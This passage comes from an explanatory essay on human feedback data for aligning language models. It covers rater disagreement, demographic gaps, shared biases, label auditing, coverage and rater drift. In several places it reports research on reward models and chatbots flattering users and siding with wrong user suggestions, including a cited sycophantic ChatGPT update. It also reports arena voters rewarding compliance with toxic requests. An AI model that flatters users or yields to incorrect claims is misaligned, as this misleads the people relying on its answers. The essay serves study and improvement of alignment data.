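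A rater who sincerely holds racist beliefs could pass every test in the table for a real difference in values, yet few people would want a hate speech filter to learn from them. The tests can separate sincere judgments from mistaken ones, but deciding which sincere judgments a system should follow takes a moral argument about who gets hurt and whose opinion should count.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The researchers compared the ratings of each quality by raters' gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and found statistically significant differences in seven of the 20 comparisons.

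| Groups compared | Quality | Reported difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men against women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black against White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black against White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
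| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. Ali and colleagues' statistical model estimates odds, so "18% lower" presumably refers to the odds of giving a higher rating. If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of rating an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man has about a 45 per cent chance. The largest effect in the table, the 40.6 per cent lower odds for helpfulness, would reduce a 50 per cent chance to 37 per cent.

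### Why groups predict so little about individuals

Other studies find hardly any difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 raters chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit that fear to the team. Ten raters judged each dilemma. In the dilemmas about empathy, the raters were grouped as from the United States, England or elsewhere, and each group chose the more empathetic action 42 per cent of the time. Women chose it 41 per cent of the time and men 43 per cent. The largest gap between age groups was 6 percentage points.

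This contradicts the results of Ali and colleagues less than it seems to. Taubenfeld and colleagues broke down their results by nationality, age and gender, but not by politics or ethnicity, which accounted for four of the seven differences in the table. They also averaged over many dilemmas. If older raters favour the gentler option at work and younger raters favour it at home, the two groups can have the same average and still disagree about most cases. Nearly all the raters came from the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study is weak evidence about raters elsewhere.

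Most of the remaining conflict arises because a gap between groups can be large enough for a study with hundreds of participants to detect easily, but too small to help much in guessing what one person will say. In the larger study by Sap and colleagues, the gender gap of 0.32 standard deviations accounts for about 2.5 per cent of the variation between people's average ratings, while the scale of racist beliefs accounts for 26 per cent. If you picked a man and a woman at random, the woman would have the higher average rating about 59 per cent of the time. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people in the same group didn't agree much about toxicity either. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

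A difference between groups can change the majority label even if it barely helps to predict individual ratings. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another consider the smacking answer harmful. Knowing a rater's group lets you guess their label correctly only 55 per cent of the time, but majority votes among 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly go in opposite directions. Models can also learn these differences. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups and used another AI model to score the trained models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

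Group effects matter most for borderline items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets, which leaves 8 per cent for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds of labelling a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters. At that ratio, if White raters have a 1 per cent chance of calling a harmless tweet sexist, Black raters have about a 5 per cent chance. If White raters split evenly on a tweet, Black raters have an 85 per cent chance of calling it sexist. A dataset of mostly clear cases will therefore show little effect of identity overall, even if identity decides many of the disputed ones.

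Some reported group effects may be statistical mistakes. If ten older raters each label 50 posts, a few strict people among them can make all older raters look strict. If labels from the same person correlate at 0.2, the 500 labels carry about as much information about older people as 46 labels from 46 different people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed datasets of harmful language with a model that gives each rater their own baseline strictness. In two of the datasets, one on offensive comments and one on hate speech, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the offensive comments had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because it didn't include individual baselines.

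The study did find that some rater characteristics matter for particular kinds of text. Hateful words affected older raters' judgements of offensiveness more than younger raters'. Raters' attitudes also had a strong influence across the study. The method deliberately shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones. Still, people's views on smacking are likely to predict their labels for the smacking answer better than their age does.

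### When experts disagree

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on attention disorders, although the gap in their average deviation was only 0.14 points.

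The disagreement followed a clear pattern. When rating how clearly each reply stated the AI's limits, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Alpha for this quality was −0.20, which means agreement was worse than chance. But most of the disagreement was about how strict to be, since Expert C gave almost every reply the same score rather than ranking them in the opposite order to Expert A.

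In interviews, Expert C said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts held different values, but unclear guidelines explain the scores about as well. Both explanations can be true, since guidelines that said whether a reminder was required might have brought the scores together even if the experts still disagreed about whether to require one.

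The interviews took place after the ratings, so the experts may have made their reasons sound tidier than they were. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each outlook is in the profession. The case against simple averaging is stronger, because a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C average to a 3, which matches neither expert's standard.

### Biases that raters share

If all five raters prefer a long answer because it looks thorough, their agreement is 100 per cent even though they share a bias. Adding raters won't reveal this bias, but questions with known answers can, as can comparing two versions of an answer that differ only in length or tone.

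Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran tests of this kind on five reward models, including some of the best available:

- For length, they compared short and padded versions of correct answers to mathematics questions. An older reward model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones had the opposite problem and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
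- For confident tone, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.
- For flattery, they used questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then sided with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

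These results are only indirect evidence about people. A reward model can learn a preference for length from people, but developers who try to remove that preference can introduce the opposite bias, as seems to have happened with the newer models. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and confident tone by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. The same method failed for flattery because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

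### Finding the biased labels

Developers can also look for the labels that teach a reward model a bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small set of comparisons that they trust. They then estimate how much the reward model's error on this trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of a label = − g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(label)

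Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers describing how an error changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how sharply the training error curves, and its inverse converts one label's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

To test the method, the researchers switched 6.56 per cent of the labels in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons to favour longer answers. The trusted set contained short, helpful answers. A switched label had a higher influence score than an untouched one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a similar test with flattering answers, the figure was 71 per cent.

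They also searched the original data, without any switched labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore good at choosing labels for review, but automatically deleting those 100 would have removed 38 good labels along with the 47 bad ones.

The results depend on the trusted set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the success rate fell to 62 per cent. For the smacking answer, choosing the trusted set is also a moral decision. Labels from the two lenient raters will look like errors if people who oppose all smacking put the set together, while labels from the other three will if defenders of parental choice do. The calculation finds labels that conflict with the chosen standard, whether the cause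 is bias or a difference in values.

### Does flattery come from preference data?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenged the view, held by many researchers, that preference comparisons cause sycophancy. That view rests partly on earlier findings that people often choose well-written answers that flatter them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models at successive stages of training. The models first learned to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then learned from preference comparisons.

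Most of the sycophancy was present after the imitation stage. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the others it stayed the same or fell. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose by a further 11.7 points in a later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check and used no preference comparisons. The imitation stage also used 7 to 43 times as many example answers as there were preference data, and its examples included the most sycophantic individual datasets.

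Human raters may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Stronger AI models had written many of the example answers, and those models had undergone preference training themselves, so some of the flattery may have come indirectly from human comparisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and that larger models may behave differently. Their results also don't show that the thumbs-up signal OpenAI partly blamed for the sycophancy of ChatGPT's April 2025 update is harmless, since none of the three models used it. Still, developers who correct only the preference labels will probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

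### Instructions, order and AI suggestions

A project's own instructions can also create a shared bias. For example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first in training comparisons. When all raters follow a one-sided instruction like this, they agree more, but their labels are biased in the same direction.

The order of items can have a similar effect. A light smack may seem mild to raters who have just read instructions for a beating, but shocking to those who have just read ten answers about bedtime. If everyone sees the items in the same order, their ratings all tend to shift in the same direction. Shuffling the items separately for each rater turns most of this bias into noise, which more labels can reduce. In preference comparisons, the team should also swap which answer comes first. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models favoured some answer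 positions over others, though that doesn't show how strongly position affects human raters.

AI suggestions can make bad labels look reliable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would call the smacking answer harmful without seeing a suggestion. Two raters picked at random would agree 52 per cent of the time. The team then shows them an AI model's suggestion that the answer is acceptable, and 40 of the 60 accept it. Only 20 raters now call the answer harmful, and agreement rises to 68 per cent. To measure the effect, a team can hide the suggestion from a random group of raters and show another group the opposite suggestion. If the labels follow whichever suggestion the raters saw, the agreement comes largely from the AI model.

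## Whose judgments and which cases are missing?

Even careful, unbiased raters can judge only the items a team shows them, and the team learns only the views of the people it hires. This leaves four kinds of gap, and each could affect the advice about the boy who hits his brother:

- Some people never label. None of the raters was a foster carer, although many foster carers look after children whose parents hit them.
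- Some cases never enter the sample, such as a teenager who hits his father.
- Some languages and places hardly appear. No rater worked in Korean.
- Some answers never reach the raters. They compared a version with the smack and one without, but both told the parent to take the boy out of the room. A rater who would rather have the brothers talk it through had no way to record that.

### Reaching a small group

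Suppose foster carers make up 5 per cent of a large rater pool, and the team assigns three random raters to each answer. If a group's share of the pool is p and each item has n raters, then

P(no rater from the group) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that an answer has no label from a foster carer is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Adding random raters helps only slowly. It takes 14 raters per answer to have an even chance of including a foster carer, and 59 to have a 95 per cent chance.

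Reserving one of the three places for a foster carer is much cheaper. The team needs 3,000 labels to cover all 1,000 answers, whereas 14 random raters per answer would produce 14,000 labels and still leave almost half the answers without a foster carer's judgment. But in a pool of 200, the ten foster carers would label 100 answers each and everyone else ten or eleven, so the team would probably have to recruit more foster carers. The other two raters can also outvote the foster carer on every answer, so the reserved place achieves little if the team keeps only the majority's verdict.

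Munir and colleagues use the term "allocation gap" for the mismatch between raters and the content they judge. They describe a study by Patton and colleagues of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members labelled more posts as aggressive than student raters did. Munir and colleagues write that the students underestimated the aggression, which treats the community members' judgment as the standard. That seems reasonable for threats that outsiders may not recognise, but Munir and colleagues also describe the community members' labelling as protective, so some of the extra labels may reflect caution. Either way, a team with only student raters would not have discovered the difference by hiring more students.

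A team can assign raters this way only if it knows their backgrounds. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, recommends borrowing from survey practice by defining the population the system will serve, setting quotas, recruiting through several channels and recording raters' backgrounds. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google's researchers published demographic tables for the chatbot's raters and acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Xu and her co-authors cite an analysis by Chalkidis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting such information after 2022. Outsiders therefore can't tell which groups are missing from those models' training data.

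### When a few people do most of the work

A varied pool of raters is of limited use if a few of them produce most of the labels, as about 20 people did for Bai and colleagues. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of 324 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts to provoke harmful answers from language models. The main results held when the researchers controlled for the most prolific workers, so concentration doesn't always change a study's conclusions.

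Who writes the examples can change what a model learns. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets of language exercises written by crowdworkers. In one, a multiple-choice test of common sense, five people had written about 70 per cent of the questions, and a model could often recognise these five from their questions alone. In another, a science quiz, a model's accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points on questions from people whose work was not in its training data.

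Those questions might just have been harder, so Geva and colleagues checked by moving a small share of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the common-sense and science datasets, so unfamiliar style caused much of the problem. There was little effect in the third dataset, which had over 400,000 examples spread more evenly among writers. A rater who only picks the better answer leaves fewer traces of style than these workers, who wrote the text, but in many preference datasets the raters also write the prompts.

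Newer public datasets divide the work among more people. One of them is Community Alignment, from researchers at Meta and their colleagues. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes it and compares it with two earlier datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Median per rater | Not in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 169,352 | 115 | Unknown | 0% |
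| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 | 66% |

The average Community Alignment rater made 65 comparisons, close to the median of 67. This suggests that the work was not concentrated among a few people, which would normally push the average far above the median. In Anthropic's data, the average is almost 1,500 comparisons per person.

### Searching for hate speech

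Datasets miss some cases because of how teams look for them. User flags miss posts that few people saw, and random sampling finds very little abuse. One estimate is that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, so a team that labelled 10,000 random tweets would find between 10 and 300 abusive ones. Many projects therefore search for words or topics that often accompany abuse.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed how badly the choice of cases can distort a classifier. The search terms behind Waseem and Hovy's widely used collection of 16,165 tweets had brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and tested it on 500 random new tweets that mentioned football or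 sport. It marked 70 per cent of them as abusive, when at most 5 per cent were. This would have happened even if the raters had labelled every tweet correctly, because the collection contained so few ordinary tweets about football.

The usual way of testing a classifier hides this problem, because the test tweets come from the same search. The classifier had an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases) of about 80 out of 100 on the original collection, but between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Those datasets also differ in their sources and definitions, which probably accounts for part of the drop. The original collection also had another weakness: a single account had written 99 per cent of the racist tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise that person's style.

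Collecting posts by keyword search can make a group's name a predictor of abuse. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80 per cent of the mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier trained on it may flag Jews' posts for mentioning that they are Jewish. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested, and warns that search terms may pick up the ordinary language of the groups a filter is meant to protect. Searching for swear words distorts the data in a different way. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the more heavily a dataset depended on keywords, the smaller the share of real abuse among its offensive posts.

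A team collecting harmful parenting advice could make the same mistake. A search for "smack" would return hundreds of arguments about smacking but miss advice to lock a boy in his bedroom for an hour. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random posts that contain the suspect words, to bring in harmless uses. Neither step would find harmful advice that doesn't contain those words, so the team also needs some items that it didn't choose by keyword.

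### Languages and places

Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The dataset is far broader than Anthropic's all-English data, but it has no raters from East Asia or Africa and nothing in Korean.

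Translating a dataset adds a language but not the situations its speakers face. A Korean version of the discipline question would still be about a problem that an English-speaking parent raised, and perhaps about a household without grandparents. Munir and colleagues argue that annotation projects often treat Western norms as universal and overlook matters such as honour and religious sensitivities. Community Alignment partly avoids this because its raters wrote many of the prompts, including every prompt after the first in a conversation.

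### Answers nobody offered

Preference comparisons can't show that a rater wanted an answer that wasn't among the options. To find out how often this matters, Zhang and colleagues prepared 60 everyday requests with three answers each, one balanced and two representing opposite values. Most of the requests concerned two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival", which stresses economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which stresses individual autonomy.

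The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 requests and picked a favourite from the three prepared answers and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. People's scores centred on the balanced answers, with many people on either side. The researchers then gave the requests to 21 leading models of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in a region on the secular and self-expressive side that contained only 41 per cent of people's scores.

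The study probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person's scores are based on about 14 choices across the two scales, so some people will look extreme by chance. Each model answered all the requests, so chance affects its scores less. But chance doesn't explain why the models were nearly all on the same side.

Drawing several answers independently from one model doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four this way, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably produce more variety in values. Asking the model in a single request for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of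 the same kind less likely.

They also tested whether models could learn a preference from each kind of data. An AI judge picked whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its picks. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions on that value only a little more often than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same AI judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn the preferences from the varied answers, but not whether people would like the resulting models better.

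In the first round of each Community Alignment conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides over the same answers. Raters gave written reasons for 44 per cent of their choices.

### Auditing the values in preference data

Researchers can look for gaps in a finished dataset by sorting its contents. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's data by hand into seven categories of value. Seeking practical information accounted for 37 per cent of the items, wisdom or knowledge for 31 per cent, well-being and peace for 6 per cent, and justice and rights for 3 per cent. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. Justice and rights was the least common category in all three, and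 made up only 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, or about eight of 19,578 items.

These percentages describe what the conversations were about. In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned 1.76 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected answers to justice and rights. The shares for knowledge were almost equal too, at 33.8 per cent of chosen answers and 33.7 per cent of rejected ones. Raters therefore had few chances to judge questions of justice, but the audit doesn't show that they cared little about justice when those questions came up. A small share may be appropriate if most users want recipes and travel tips, though it leaves little material for learning how to handle the exceptions.

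Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate these two questions. A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways in which its paired answers differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer people choose. To find both without a list of values drawn up in advance, the researchers took these steps:

1. Software computes an embedding of each answer and subtracts one from the other.
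2. A small neural network reduces these differences to 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
3. A language model examines examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second check discards descriptions that don't fit.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

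In PRISM, the paired answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content and values, as its designers had intended. Across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67 per cent of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so they describe much of what raters respond to but miss a good deal as well. Some of the effects were large:

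| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two models. Its voters often chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that refused, while Anthropic's raters tended to prefer the refusal. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that arena voters had little preference for less harmful answers. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the model on conflicting preferences. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the LMArena labels most affected, a reward model's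 accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

The result on sustainability shows a drawback of deliberately varying a model's answers. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant. The model had apparently mentioned it to make its answers differ, and raters sensibly chose other answers. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give environmental advice lower scores even when a user asks for it.

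### What weighting can repair

If a group is present but too small, a team can count its labels more heavily. This method, called poststratification, gives each rater the weight

weight = group's share of users / group's share of raters

Suppose people over 65 are 20 per cent of a chatbot's users but only ten of its 200 raters. Weighting the raters to match the users gives each of the ten a weight of 4 and everyone else about 0.84. This corrects the group's influence on the average but makes the estimate noisier. A standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, puts the effective number of raters at about 136.

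If only one rater is over 65, that person's weight is 40 and the effective number falls to 23. One person's opinion about smacking then represents a fifth of the users. With no rater over 65, the formula divides by zero. This can happen in practice, since nobody who answered the InstructGPT survey was over 64. Weighting also assumes that the older people who sign up for rating work resemble those who don't, and the labels can't be used to check this.

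Weighting raters also can't make up for choices missing from the options. If every option tells the parent to take the boy out of the room, counting some raters four times can't show how many would have preferred a talk between the brothers.

A reward model scores any new person's question by generalising from the labels it has. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested how well this works by training small reward models on 25 overlapping samples of raters. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of the models and new to the other five. On Community Alignment's English data, the models did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain this. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed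 to include more people with less education, so something about that round may be responsible. Whatever the cause, the models had not learned to predict this group's choices well from everyone else's.

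## Why do raters' standards move while they work?

Suppose a foster carer joins the rater pool and labels 2,000 answers about parenting over six weeks. She marks the answer with the light smack as acceptable in the first week and harmful in the sixth, although the guidelines haven't changed. A single reversal could be random wavering. But if most of her reversals go from acceptable to harmful, her boundary between the two has moved, and her early labels mean something different from her late ones.

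The right response depends on why the rater's standard moved. If she learned something from the first few hundred cases, her later labels are probably better, and the team should ask her to redo the early ones. If she got tired, the team should trust her early labels instead. If the team began sending her a different mix of answers, neither set is clearly better.

### Learning from the cases

Guidelines can't cover every case, so raters fill in the gaps as they go. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of a category as new cases appear. They studied people who sorted web pages by topic. Someone looking for pages about travel will readily accept a hotel's website, but a shop selling suitcases may make them first question what counts as travel.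 By then they may already have labelled a dozen similar pages. When machine-learning experts sorted the same pages twice, about four weeks apart, they gave the same label only about 82 per cent of the time.

The researchers built a tool that lets people put off such decisions. Besides "yes" and "no", it has a "could be" area, and labellers can sort pages into groups and name them. A labeller can keep all the luggage shops in one group and move the whole group to "yes" or "no" after deciding about them. People labelled more consistently with this tool than with an ordinary interface. The foster carer could use it to group punishments that leave no mark, such as a light smack or an hour in a locked bedroom. She would then treat them alike in week one and week six, though she would still have to judge for herself whether they are harmful.

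Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when they watched nine practitioners write criteria for good language model output and grade examples by hand. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the examples, but had to do some grading to work out what their criteria were. Some added a criterion after meeting a new kind of fault, and others reinterpreted an existing one. The researchers call this criteria drift. A study of nine people can't show how common it is, but it is a good reason to distrust guidelines that a team wrote before reading any answers.

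In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 25 raters, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers. The raters looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

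On average, raters kept 65 per cent of the labels for a technique. The total hardly changed, from 1,821 labels to 1,816, so the raters as a group had moved labels between techniques rather than become more ready to see manipulation. They kept about three quarters of the labels for flattery but only 41 per cent of those for "liking", a vaguer technique that they often replaced with something more specific. Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency.

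Markiewicz and colleagues think the raters became more competent. They worked faster and felt more certain, and the experts described about one more possible consequence per dialogue than at first. Agreement between experts rose slightly, from an alpha of 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement between the other raters stayed about the same. The researchers also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested it on the dialogues from the middle weeks. It scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones, on a scale where 1 means its labels match the raters' exactly.

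That gain is weak evidence of better labels. The raters had attended a question-and-answer session after the first week, before they labelled the test dialogues. The late examples and the test labels may therefore share conventions that the early examples lack, whether or not those conventions are better. The session also makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from practice. A second group that attended the session but skipped the middle dialogues would have helped to separate the effect of the session from that of practice.

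### Two opposite effects of rare cases

Raters can also widen a category when examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue. At first half the dots were blue. For some participants the share then fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them or offered them money to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer shades blue. Participants also widened their definitions of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when these became rare.

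Of these, the proposals are the closest to value labels. Suppose a filter removes the worst parenting answers before they reach the foster carer. The light smack is now among the worst things she sees, and she may start calling it harmful. If all the raters do this, the share of answers labelled harmful could stay the same even as the chatbot's advice improves every month.

Other studies have found the reverse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the blasts when only 10 per cent of the images showed them, and a smaller share when blasts were more common. At 10 per cent, taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because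 a majority vote amplifies an error that most people make.

Missing rare cases can be a sensible policy. Signal detection theory, which studies how people decide from uncertain evidence, shows why. Let p be the share of answers that are harmful. A rater reads an answer and forms an impression of it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that impression would be if the answer were harmful than if it were harmless. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the rater makes the fewest mistakes by calling the answer harmful only when

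likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p

When half the answers are harmful, the threshold is 1. When 10 per cent are harmful, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the rater needs much stronger evidence to call an answer harmful. Suppose the rater's impressions of harmful and harmless answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart.

| | Half harmful, threshold 1 | 10% harmful, threshold 1 | 10% harmful, threshold 9 |
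| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers missed | 16% | 16% | 54% |
| Harmless answers called harmful | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| All answers labelled wrongly | 16% | 16% | 7% |

Raising the threshold to 9 cuts the total number of mistakes by more than half, but the rater now misses over half of the harmful answers. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 again. So a team that scores its raters on plain accuracy rewards them for missing rare harms, even if it cares about those harms most.

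The formula assumes that there is a right answer and that the rater has some idea how rare the positives are. Both were true in the blood cell study, where each cell either was or wasn't a blast, the students had practised with feedback, and the researchers told them the share of blasts before each block. In the dot study, participants had no outside standard for where blue ended and nobody told them whether they were right, so they probably judged each dot partly against the ones they had just seen. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They found that people widened a category as it became rarer when they got no feedback, but tended to become more cautious when they did.

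Epping and colleagues also varied feedback, in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images had no feedback, and 20 per cent of these showed blasts in every condition. The rest came with the correct answer, and blasts appeared in 20 per cent of them for some users and in half for others. Users in the 20 per cent group missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts among the images without feedback. Those in the other group missed fewer but raised more false alarms. They also saw more blasts overall, in about 30 per cent of all images compared with 20, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the feedback from that of the higher overall share of blasts.

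Most value labelling is more like judging the dots than the blood cells, because raters seldom learn whether they were right. When harmful answers become rare, the greater danger is therefore probably that raters will count more kinds of answers as harmful. But many platforms mix in test items with approved labels and score raters on them. If nearly all of those items are harmless, the scoring may teach raters to let doubtful answers pass.

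### Fatigue and elapsed time

Fatigue is easiest to study where answers can be right or wrong. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat and truck. Only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred pictures than on the first. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15 per cent correct around the middle of the session and then recovered. Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so a team that relied on those checks would have kept their labels.

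Fewer than one worker in a hundred declined this much, but the task was short and easy, so the result is weak evidence about people who read descriptions of abuse all day. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning.

Tiredness doesn't always move a rater's boundary. If the foster carer starts clicking at random, her labels only become noisier, but if she skims and misses remarks like the one about the smack, she will label more leniently.

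Teams that collect value labels often track agreement between raters instead of accuracy. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Most of the tweets came in seven batches, and agreement (measured by kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The researchers then sorted the tweets by the time between the first and last students' labels.

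| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
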